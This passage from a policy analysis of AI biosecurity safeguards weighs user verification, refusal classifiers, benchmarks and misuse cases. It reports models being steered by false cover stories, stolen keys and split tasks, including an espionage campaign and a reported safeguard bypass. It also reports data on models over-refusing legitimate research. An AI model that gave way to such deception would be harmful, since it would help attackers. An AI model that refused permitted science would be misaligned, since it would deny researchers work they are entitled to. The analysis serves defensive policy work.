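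The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested whether leaving data out of protein models has a lasting effect. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that the filtering was effective and selective, but didn't necessarily hold up against further training. The accompanying paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), compares the models on viral and non-viral proteins and estimates that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. The cost rises with model size, but specialised biological models are usually small.

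This is a good argument for the *Science* proposal. If restoring the missing capability takes so little computing, the remaining obstacle is getting the data, which the proposal would control. It can't do much about data already public, since anyone may have kept a copy, which is presumably why the researchers concentrate on new data. So its benefit would start small and grow as laboratories produce results that older datasets don't contain.

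Under this proposal, our vaccine designer could ask a model the antibody question without showing any credentials. She would need them only to download data such as new measurements of how mutations change a dangerous virus. She would have to prove her identity far less often than under a scheme that checks the model's answers to her. But Pannu says that no expert-backed framework yet identifies which datasets pose a meaningful risk, and until one exists, nobody can say how much data would be restricted.

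Guerra supports a similar idea in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). She notes that drug companies already keep much of their data private, so she is more concerned about open tools and datasets from universities and research institutes. She wants large public projects to produce the data that medicine needs, with tiered access to the most easily misused parts. Axios adds the objection that restricting public data risks slowing science.

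### Signed records of how a design was made

A synthesis company that receives an unfamiliar sequence can't easily tell whether somebody designed it for a safe purpose. In *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (RAND, 2026), Berke, Kilian and colleagues propose giving the company a trustworthy record of the design process.

Each design tool would write a structured record of what it did. Every record would include a hash, a short code computed from the record before it, so altering an early record would break the link to all the later ones. The computer would sign the records with a cryptographic key tied to its hardware, which would make them hard to forge and hard for the signer to disown. The records would also go into a log that accepts new records but doesn't let anyone change old ones. If our designer improved her protein with three different tools, she could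 send the company one trail covering all three.

Such a trail would show what the tools did but not why she used them. An attacker could work under an innocent-sounding project name or use a tool that keeps no records. A missing trail would look suspicious only once most honest designers were sending one, and that could take a long time if participation is voluntary.

Berke and colleagues consider the technology mature. They see the main obstacles as these: nobody yet governs the shared infrastructure, the burden would fall unevenly across the research community, and few institutions can review the records. They therefore recommend designing the governance before spending more on the technology, while synthesis companies run a voluntary pilot. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) also lists checking such logs before making DNA among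 its priorities.

### RAND's argument for friction at every stage

RAND's own strategy is the best counterargument to rejecting model safeguards on the basis of its open-weight findings. Guerra describes four parts to the strategy: managing access to information, keeping materials from bad actors, detecting misuse early, and responding to and attributing attacks fast enough to deter them. RAND (2026) divides the work into nine measures.

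| Purpose in RAND's strategy | Number of measures | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for open models, managed access to sensitive systems |
| Restrict materials | 1 | Wider screening of products and customers |
| Detect misuse | 2 | Real-time monitoring of AI use, sharing of warning signs |
| Deter attacks | 3 | Early warning, attribution, rapid outbreak response |

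Only one of the nine is about materials. At least four are about AI tools or their use, and these include managed access of the kind Carter and Butchello describe.

RAND recommends so many layers because attackers differ. Cutting off materials or information may stop a lone individual with few resources. A state can work around these restrictions, but is more likely to hold back if it expects an attack to fail or investigators to trace it back. Guerra similarly says that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but won't slow a sophisticated state programme.

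The organisations that run different layers can also share evidence. If the user who sent the three harmless requests then orders part of a viral gene, the AI provider sees only the requests and the synthesis company sees only the order. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises RAND's view that combining such signals requires a central way to share information, which no company can build alone. An AI provider would still need to monitor its own model to have evidence to share.

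A provider's monitoring has already mattered in at least one case. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic would not have detected this activity if those users had been running an open model on their own machines.

Controls on materials may also depend on controls on information more than the fourth position implies. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a frontier model. A plan is far from a weapon, but if a model can improve plans for getting dangerous material, it could weaken the controls that are supposed to make its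 answers harmless.

### How far hosted models are ahead

Hosted filters are most useful when the models behind them can do things that open models can't. In August 2025 the difference in biology looked small. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, and open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. To estimate the worst case, OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at harmful biology. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the resulting model still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "high" level of biological risk.

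The closed models have since become much more capable. In the most specific recent comparison, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. The comparison doesn't include Mythos 5.1, the model that Anthropic treats as able to give significant help with a known weapon, so the strongest restricted models probably have a larger lead than SaferAI's result suggests. Moonshot says that its Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although this refers to general ability.

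*BioTIER* (2026) tested how well 52 models refused dangerous biology requests. The best open-weight model scored 47.1%, far below the best closed models. When the researchers retested four closed models a few weeks later, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score had risen by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15 and Grok 4.20's by 12. A company that hosts its model can strengthen or weaken its safeguards within weeks, but a developer that has published the weights can't change the safeguards in copies people have already downloaded.

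On this evidence, hosted models probably lead open models in biology by only months. A filter on the newest hosted model can therefore delay an attacker who needs that model's help, but once an open model catches up, the filter mostly affects people who choose to keep using the hosted one. A delay of months could matter greatly if governments used it to close the gaps in DNA screening, but RAND expects some of its nine measures to take years to build.

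## Whether knowing the user reduces errors

As long as hosted models are more capable than those people can run themselves, the companies hosting them have to decide which sensitive requests to answer. Finding out about users costs money and intrudes on their privacy, so a company should do it only if it improves those decisions. Simple arithmetic shows when it does.

### When a provider should answer

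Let p be the probability that a request is malicious, given everything the provider knows. B is the benefit that a legitimate user gets from the answer, and L is the loss if the answer goes to an attacker. On average, answering brings a benefit of (1 − p) × B and a loss of p × L. The benefit is larger only if

p < B / (B + L)

so the provider should answer below that threshold and block above it. If L is 1,000 times B, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

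B and L measure only the difference the answer makes. A researcher who can use a slightly weaker model instead loses little if the answer is blocked, so B is small. If an attacker could get the same answer from an open model, L is small too.

A classifier's flag raises p, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the increase. In terms of odds,

odds of malice after a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

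The likelihood ratio is the share of malicious requests that the classifier flags, divided by the share of harmless requests that it flags. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, shows that with a base rate of 1%, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of at least 99 for half of its flags to be right. By the same arithmetic, a base rate of 1 in 100,000 would require a ratio of almost 100,000.

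### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of malicious requests and 0.5% of harmless ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 190. Anonymous users send 10 million biology requests, of which 100 are malicious. The classifier flags 95 of those and about 50,000 harmless ones, so about 0.19% of its flags are correct.

Suppose that only 1 in 1,000,000 requests from verified users is malicious, instead of 1 in 100,000. With the same classifier, a flagged request from this group has only about a 0.019% chance of being malicious.

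| | Anonymous user | Verified user |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of malice before a flag | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| Probability of malice after a flag | 0.19% | 0.019% |
| L is 100 times B (threshold about 1%) | Answer | Answer |
| L is 1,000 times B (threshold about 0.1%) | Block | Answer |
| L is 10,000 times B (threshold about 0.01%) | Block | Block |

Ten million requests from verified users would include 10 malicious ones. If the provider answered the requests that the classifier flags, it would help with about 50,000 legitimate requests and 9 or 10 malicious ones. The benefit would outweigh the harm if a malicious request does 1,000 times as much harm as a legitimate one does good, but not if it does 10,000 times as much.

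In this example, verification changes the decision only if L is between roughly 530 and 5,300 times B. With a smaller L, the provider should answer flagged requests from all users, and with a larger L, it should block them all. The range would be wider if verification lowered the base rate by more than a factor of ten. So the value of knowing who someone is depends on how far it lowers p and how bad the worst outcome is.

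Verification lets the provider avoid many false positives in exchange for a few more false negatives. To reduce both kinds of error, the provider would have to loosen the rule for verified users and also tighten it for anonymous ones.

A real provider would have to estimate the base rates. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against AI-generated deception, recommends calculating the share of correct alarms across a plausible range of base rates, because they are rarely known precisely. In our example, a tenfold error in the estimate would matter as much as verification does. The paper also notes that more false alarms can be acceptable when the intervention is milder. For example, a bank might reasonably call a customer back before a large transfer on evidence too weak to justify blocking routine calls. A provider of biology models could similarly hold a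 flagged answer for a quick review.

### Professionals and attackers

The example assumes that an answer is worth the same to everyone, but professionals probably lose more when an answer is blocked. Weidener and colleagues note that a refusal at any step of an automated protein-design pipeline ends the whole run. If an answer is worth ten times as much to a professional as to an ordinary user, the threshold in the last row of the table rises from about 0.01% to about 0.1%, and the provider should answer the verified professional after all. However, L may also be larger for professionals, since trained scientists can do more with a dangerous answer. If B and L both rise tenfold, the threshold does not change.

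The classifier is also likely to make more mistakes on professionals' requests. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured a similar effect in detectors of AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector scored well on a standard measure of accuracy, but when attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was set to catch 80% of them, only 7.6% of its alerts were right. If attacks made up 0.1% of cases, only 0.4% would be right. At the 2% rate, 11.7% of alerts were right if all the harmless cases were ordinary, but only 3.9% if they all resembled attacks.

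Most of a virologist's harmless requests resemble attacks. Suppose the classifier in our example flagged half of them. Its likelihood ratio for virologists would then be 1.9 instead of 190, and a flagged request from a verified virologist would have about a 0.0002% chance of being malicious. The provider should then answer even if L is 10,000 times B. But it would rely almost entirely on its estimate of how rare malice is among verified virologists, because the classifier would add hardly any evidence.

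Changing the threshold may not help. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that if some harmless cases get the highest possible score, a monitor can't flag anything without flagging them too.

The base rate of malicious requests among verified users may not stay low, either, because attackers have a reason to seek out the group with the loosest rule. If verified users send a million requests and one is malicious, nine more malicious requests would raise the rate to that of anonymous users, and the looser rule would no longer be justified.

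*BioTIER* gives some idea of what attackers can gain by choosing between AI models, which it calls "model shopping". The most permissive of the 52 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models should refuse to answer for the general public. In a July retest of four leading closed models, about 60% of the prompts got an answer from at least one model, though Claude Opus 4.8 contributed nothing to that total. These results show that a permissive model is easy to find, but they don't measure how often attackers look for one.

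### False positives in biology and chemistry

Measured likelihood ratios for AI models can be far below 190. *BioFirewall* tested how often Claude models refused to engage when given toxin sequences and harmless sequences to screen. Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins and 6.6% of the harmless sequences, a ratio of 11.5. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% and 37.6%, a ratio of 2.2, and Haiku 4.5 refused no toxins at all. These ratios probably overstate how well a refusal identifies malice, because many people who work with toxins are doing legitimate research.

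False positives also become more common as the science gets harder. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder graduate-level set. Larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives while catching as many attacks, so part of the problem may disappear as classifiers improve. It was still severe in mid-2026, when Fable 5's first biology classifier blocked about a third of the harmless exam questions in one small test.

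*Forbidden Science* (2025) was an early attempt to compare how different models treat identical requests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. According to Weidener and colleagues, it found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of prompts about controlled substances, while a Mistral model tried to answer all of them.

Weidener and colleagues' own benchmark, RefusalBench, tests whether a model refuses the right things. It has 47 sets of matched protein-design prompts and 15 control prompts that ask for something harmful without giving a defensive or medical reason. The table below shows how often some of the models refused.

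| Model | Ordinary human proteins | Toxins and the most tightly controlled organisms | Harmful controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

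Refusing more often doesn't necessarily make a model safer. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, refusals of work on ordinary human proteins more than doubled, but refusals in the most dangerous group were already at 100%. Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything, so its refusals provide almost no evidence that a request is dangerous.

Weidener and colleagues rate Grok 4.20 as the best at telling the groups apart because it has the largest gap between the first two columns. But the prompts in the second column still describe legitimate research, so whether Grok or Gemini makes fewer errors depends partly on who is asking. If verified vaccine designers sent those prompts, Gemini's record would be better, since it answered most of them and still refused nearly all the harmful controls. If anonymous users sent them, many people would prefer Grok's record.

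BioTIER builds this distinction into its prompts. Of the 398 prompts that models should refuse to answer for the general public, 249 concern the most dangerous knowledge and 149 concern dual-use biomedical research that its designers would let verified researchers access. Another 144 are harmless, though many are close to sensitive topics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the restricted prompts, the highest share of any model, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, while most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts.

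Safeguards can become stricter without blocking many more harmless prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro became much stricter between the two BioTIER runs, but the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points, so some errors can evidently be corrected without information about the user.

### Dangerous requests that get through

Published figures for false negatives come mainly from tests like these. Sonnet 4.6 answered 3.6% of BioTIER's restricted prompts. All four Claude models in RefusalBench refused the harmful controls in all 75 trials, but with so few trials the true miss rate could be almost 5%. Neither benchmark used jailbreaks, so an attacker who used them would probably get answers more often.

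The results are much worse when the danger isn't visible in the words. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a hidden hazard. In one hidden-hazard task, the user asks for help producing a protein and attaches its sequence, and only analysing the file would reveal that the protein is toxic. One routine task, designing molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, resembles work on antivenom.

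Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% for routine tasks and from 1% to 62% for hazardous ones. Nearly every system refused the routine tasks more often, which implies a likelihood ratio below one, so a refusal was slight evidence that a task was safe. Wintermute and colleagues chose tasks to expose this weakness, and the systems would probably do better on ordinary traffic, but an attacker can choose tasks in the same way.

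Most of these refusals came from the providers' filters, which acted before the model had examined the files. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. When Wintermute and colleagues told GPT-5.5 and Grok to judge whether each task was dangerous rather than carry it out, the models correctly refused 14.5–19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. The improvement is small and based on the few runs that the filters let through. It suggests that some of the missing information is in the user's files and that knowing the user's name wouldn't supply it.

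None of these tests measures how many real attackers get through. A provider can't easily count them in its own traffic, because an undetected malicious request looks like a harmless one.

### Adding information about the user

Wybitul expects verified context to reduce both wrongful refusals and wrongful answers, but gives only an argument for this, without measurements. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) supports part of the argument. It tested detectors that read a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests about the same topics. The main detectors blocked most of the harmless requests, and alternatives that blocked fewer of them missed many of the harmful ones. The paper recommends using authenticated evidence of a user's role and authorisation directly in the decision, and not letting a high danger score automatically override that evidence. It didn't test a complete system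 that works this way.

Unverified information about a user can make a safeguard less accurate. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that students sent to AI models from 2024 while defending computer systems in a national competition. Every request was legitimate, yet the models refused 12.2%. They refused 21.8% of the requests in which students said they were authorised, and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers reworded the same requests to remove the claims of authorisation, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Students may also have mentioned authorisation mainly when their requests were alarming, but that would explain only part of the gap.

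Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate claims like the students' with jailbreaks. The credentialed-researcher prompt in RefusalBench didn't make Claude refuse less either. The students' claims were true, but the models couldn't check them, so Campbell and colleagues' study doesn't show what a verified credential would have done.

Other experiments show that a model's impression of the user can also cause the opposite error, complying with harmful requests. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), changing a model's internal representation of the user's intent from adversarial to benign reduced its refusal rate for harmful requests from 98% to 62%. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that adding user profiles to assistants with memory of past conversations made harmful requests about 7% more successful. These findings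 suggest that providers should give a model only information that they have reason to trust, but they don't count against checking credentials.

More encouraging results come from less closely related fields. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes a system that suggests relevant background information to analysts investigating possible computer intrusions. On one dataset, it reduced simulated analysts' false positives by 35–80%, though the information concerned the alerts rather than anyone's identity. *PSG-Agent* (2025) proposes a safeguard that takes the user's profile into account, but its test scenarios cover areas such as finance, medicine and education rather than dual-use science.

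The benefit of verified context is hard to measure, partly because the right answer can depend on that context. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three experts sorted 150 cybersecurity requests into equal groups of harmless, high-risk and ambiguous requests. The ambiguous group includes requests with incomplete information about authorisation or the target, for which either limited help or a refusal could be reasonable. A test that gives a safeguard only the text of such a request can't establish whether the safeguard made a mistake.

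RefusalBench, BioTIER and BioSecBench-Refusal don't compare a safeguard's errors with and without verified information about the user. BioTIER and BioSecBench-Refusal support looser rules for verified scientists but don't test them. A provider with a verification programme could start by running BioTIER's 149 prompts on dual-use research through verified and anonymous accounts. This would show how many wrongful refusals verification prevents. To measure how many wrongful answers it causes, the provider would also need to know how many of its verified users mean harm.

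## Whether wrongdoers can obtain or imitate the right context

An attacker who joins a group of verified users, or passes for a member, gets the group's looser rules. They might invent a purpose, use somebody else's account, set up an organisation that looks legitimate, or already hold a real post in a laboratory. They might also split the work so finely that no single request needs an explanation.

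Most of the evidence comes from AI developers' reports on accounts they have banned, so it leaves out attackers nobody caught. Anthropic published most of these reports and also offers the verified access it recommends as a remedy.

### False stories

The campaign against about 30 targets that Brown and colleagues describe was an espionage operation, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The targets included technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Claude then did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

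The stated purpose failed as evidence because nobody had checked it. But the operators couldn't hide the volume of their activity, which peaked at several requests per second. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts, but this came too late to stop some of the intrusions.

Someone who pretends to be working on a vaccine and asks a few questions a day would probably be harder to notice, since that is a normal pace for a biologist, but they would also have to keep up the pretense for much longer.

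### Stolen and shared accounts

A thief who takes over a verified scientist's account doesn't need to invent a cover story, because the provider has already checked the scientist's identity, affiliation and purpose. Those details are accurate, but they don't describe the person using the account.

Many thefts involve API keys, the secret codes that programs use to identify an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that thieves can sell a stolen key or use it themselves at the owner's expense, and that the activity appears to be the owner's. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks. In these cases the thieves took the keys from Anthropic's customers, not from Anthropic.

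Restricting a model also makes access to it more valuable. Anthropic reports that some groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes. One Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. It said it wanted an unreleased Claude model, but it didn't get one.

Past conduct becomes more useful when identity checks fail. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time, so a provider has to watch for abnormal behaviour over a longer period. If our vaccine designer has worked on influenza for a year and requests from her account suddenly concern an unrelated toxin, the provider can ask her employer whether she is still the one using it. A careful thief who stays close to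 her usual work would be much harder to spot, but the filters that apply even to verified users would still block the most dangerous requests.

Sharing an account makes its history less informative. Anthropic found a reseller using one account to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for a project on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable immune defences. The classifiers didn't block it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. A reviewer trying to infer this customer's purpose from the account's other conversations would have been reading about other people's work.

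### Fake accounts and front organisations

An ordinary account proves very little about who is using it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to train their own models on Claude's answers. A single reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and new accounts replaced those Anthropic banned. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek employees to a congressional committee.

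Anthropic responded with stricter checks on education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes the fraudsters had used most. Getting into a vetted programme is presumably harder than opening thousands of ordinary accounts. In its September report, Anthropic says it has not observed distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which the public can't use. This is mildly encouraging, but the company may have missed an attempt.

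A front organisation is harder to set up because it needs a history. In the cybersecurity programme, a small testing firm without recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and provide evidence of recent work, such as a client reference. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also asks applicants for sources that its reviewers can check independently. These requirements would stop a newly invented company, but a government could meet them by planning ahead.

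The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme developed biological weapons, but most of its thousands of researchers believed that they were doing basic or defensive work. A Biopreparat scientist could have passed an identity check, shown real publications and described her purpose honestly. Feldman and colleagues propose a scheme that relies on institutions to vouch for their researchers, but Biopreparat itself was running the deception.

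A content filter can still help when an institutional affiliation is misleading. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to work at a military research institute. The blocked request and this discrepancy led Anthropic to investigate, and it found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days.

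Anthropic describes the people in its five biology cases as working scientists and doesn't claim that they intended harm. They had clearly evaded its rules on where people may use Claude, but these aren't cases of an attacker getting through a verification programme. When the company examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A provider that treated every such institution as a front would mostly be blocking civilian science.

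Companies that sell materials face the same deception. Anthropic describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to draft enquiries that presented the buyer as part of an unnamed research organisation. If the main controls moved to DNA synthesis companies, those companies would therefore need to recognise front organisations too.

### Insiders

The anthrax letters of 2001 are the standard example of the insider problem. Someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in the United States, killing five people and making 17 others ill. In 2010 the US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins had spent years working on anthrax vaccines and helped investigators analyse the spores.

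That finding remains disputed. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors had charged him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found the genetic evidence consistent with the spores having come from a flask Ivins kept, but concluded that the science alone couldn't establish their origin. The Government Accountability Office later criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have made the powder undetected. Whoever posted the spores, they probably came from a laboratory, because the attacker used a strain that research laboratories worked with.

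If the Justice Department identified the right man, every kind of context in this case would have favoured the attacker. His identity and affiliation were genuine, he had a long professional record, and questions about growing anthrax would have fitted his job.

The remaining safeguards are universal limits and supervision by people who know the work. A vaccine programme may need to grow a pathogen, but it rarely needs help turning one into a weapon, so a provider can refuse that help to every user. An employer can restrict access to materials and notice unexplained laboratory work, which an AI provider can't see.

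A provider may see things that an employer doesn't. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a researcher redesigning toxins told Claude to describe a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vaguely in progress reports for a national programme. That could be a warning sign, but scientists also keep details vague to protect unpublished results.

### Divided tasks

A user who divides a project among many requests never has to state its purpose. Anthropic reports that an Iranian group building surveillance software had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, but that its safeguards were less consistent when the group spread the work over smaller sessions. The group used accounts in 16 separate organisations, so no single account's history contained all the work.

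Identity checks make it harder for one person to open many accounts, because someone can create ten email addresses in minutes but would need ten suitable people or stolen identities to get ten verified accounts. The provider can still monitor activity across sessions if it has kept the records.

No provider can see the whole project if the user divides it among several companies' models. The platform behind the chikungunya application sent a competitor's model some requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI developers affected, which at least gave them a reason to check their own records.

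### The suspension of Fable 5

A safeguard can also fail for reasons unrelated to who is asking. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Shortly afterwards, the US government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

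On 12 June the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government, Amazon and other partners. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had reached only its safety margin and exposed no capability unique to Mythos. This is the company's assessment of its own product, although it says government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

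Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but wrongly flags more routine coding and debugging than before. Anthropic doesn't say how much more, so outsiders can't judge whether the change was justified for a technique that Anthropic considered minor. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

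If Anthropic had already verified nationality, it could have kept serving US citizens. But nationality is poor evidence of a person's intentions, and checking it wouldn't have fixed the bypass. Knowing who the users were did help some organisations regain access sooner. On 26 June, the government approved returning Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, before it lifted the controls on Fable 5, even though Mythos has fewer safeguards.

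### Protecting verified accounts

A verified account can be trusted only if its login is secure. Users can be tricked into typing a password or one-time code into a fake website, but a physical security key or a passkey (a cryptographic credential, often stored on the user's device) works only with the genuine site. According to Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*, OpenAI requires this kind of sign-in, called phishing-resistant, for members of its cybersecurity access programme. Yubico makes such keys, and OpenAI has arranged for its users to buy them at preferential prices.

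Short-lived API keys limit how long a stolen key remains useful. Anthropic suggests that ordinary customers replace their keys about every 90 days, but the cybersecurity programme requires replacement at least every seven. A 90-day key stolen at a random moment works for another 45 days on average, and a seven-day key for another three and a half. From 15 December 2026, even the programme's lowest tier requires phishing-resistant sign-in and no longer accepts long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends that software instead prove its identity through the customer's own systems and receive temporary credentials. These measures help little against a thief who controls the owner's computer and can take each new credential as it arrives.

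For offensive security work, Anthropic also requires organisations to use devices they control, restrict outgoing network traffic and carry out background checks. Anthropic's software can enforce the rules on keys, but applicants attest to other controls, such as background checks, and a front organisation could do so falsely.

Approval for particular work limits what someone can do with a verified account. In the cybersecurity programme, the default approval covers only an organisation's own systems, and each service it offers to customers needs separate approval. In-house testing teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target has authorised each test before it begins. A similar rule in biology might tie our vaccine designer's access to her influenza project, so that someone who stole her account would need new approval to get help with another virus. The cybersecurity programme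 also leaves the biology safeguards in place, so a hacker wrongly admitted to it doesn't get access to restricted biology help.

Monitoring has to continue after admission because a legitimate user's account can be stolen, or the user can later decide to do harm. The cybersecurity programme requires data retention by default, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated monitoring that checks for signs of stolen credentials and attempts to develop biological capabilities, and sends warnings to the customer. Warning the customer makes sense when it is the victim of a theft or employs a lone insider, but if the customer is a front organisation, the warning goes to the people responsible for the misuse.

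### Whether being traceable deters misuse

An identity check that fails to keep someone out might still discourage them from misusing the model, because it records their name. How strongly it discourages them depends on whether investigators would find the right person and on what that person stands to lose. The risk of being identified should matter to most university scientists, who could lose their careers, but much less to someone whose government supports the work or who expects to die in an attack.

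The distillation campaigns are evidence that traceability doesn't reliably deter well-protected actors. Anthropic used technical records to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and matched some of Moonshot's activity to senior employees' public profiles. These accounts were fraudulent, so a provider can sometimes trace misuse without an identity check. But after publicly accusing Moonshot in February, Anthropic reported finding another network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to Moonshot.

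Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cybersecurity rules between March 2025 and March 2026, but a ban alone does little to deter someone who can open another account. An identity check makes a ban harder to escape, because the provider can recognise the same person when they apply again.

Some people who expect scrutiny conceal their identity and continue. A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals used an anonymous email address and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic says its classifiers confined this work to its weakest models, where Claude gave mostly clerical help. The classifiers limited the assistance even though Anthropic hadn't verified the user.

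The anthrax investigation shows how slow tracing can be even when few people have access to the material. The FBI took nearly seven years to prepare a case against Ivins. It had first focused publicly on another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government later cleared and compensated. Records of AI use might have shortened the search by showing who had asked relevant questions, but many researchers at the same laboratory would have had good reasons to ask them.

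The number of banned accounts doesn't measure how many people verification has deterred, because people who decide not to try are not counted. Verification probably deters opportunists and professionals who have a lot to lose and would be using their own names. Secure sign-in therefore matters for deterrence as well as prevention, because a thief who can act under a scientist's name has little reason to fear being traced, and the scientist may have to explain what the thief did.

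## What monitoring and verification cost in privacy

The records that could help investigators trace an attacker mostly describe people who have done nothing wrong. When our vaccine designer joins a verified-access programme, the provider learns her name, her employer and the aim of her work, and monitoring records what she asks. A hacker, a court order or a careless employee could expose any of it.

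| What a safeguard may collect | What it is for | What a leak could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document, sometimes with a photo of the user's face | Checking who the applicant is | Material for identity theft |
| Employer, qualifications, biosafety certificates | Checking that the applicant is a working scientist | Who handles dangerous agents, and where |
| Project description or grant papers | Checking the purpose | Research plans that competitors haven't seen |
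| Prompts, attached files and answers over time | Finding patterns of misuse | Unpublished results, patentable designs, patient data |
| Alerts and decisions about access | Enforcing the rules | That someone came under suspicion, rightly or wrongly |

Some of this damage is permanent, because the designer can't make a leaked sequence secret again. In Europe, an invention generally has to be new to the public when the inventor applies for a patent. Sending a design to an AI provider in confidence doesn't make it public, but a thief who posts it online might. European patent law makes an exception for an evident abuse against the inventor, but only if she applies within six months of the leak. Patient data can be sensitive even without names, because a rare mutation, a hospital and a date may be enough to identify someone.

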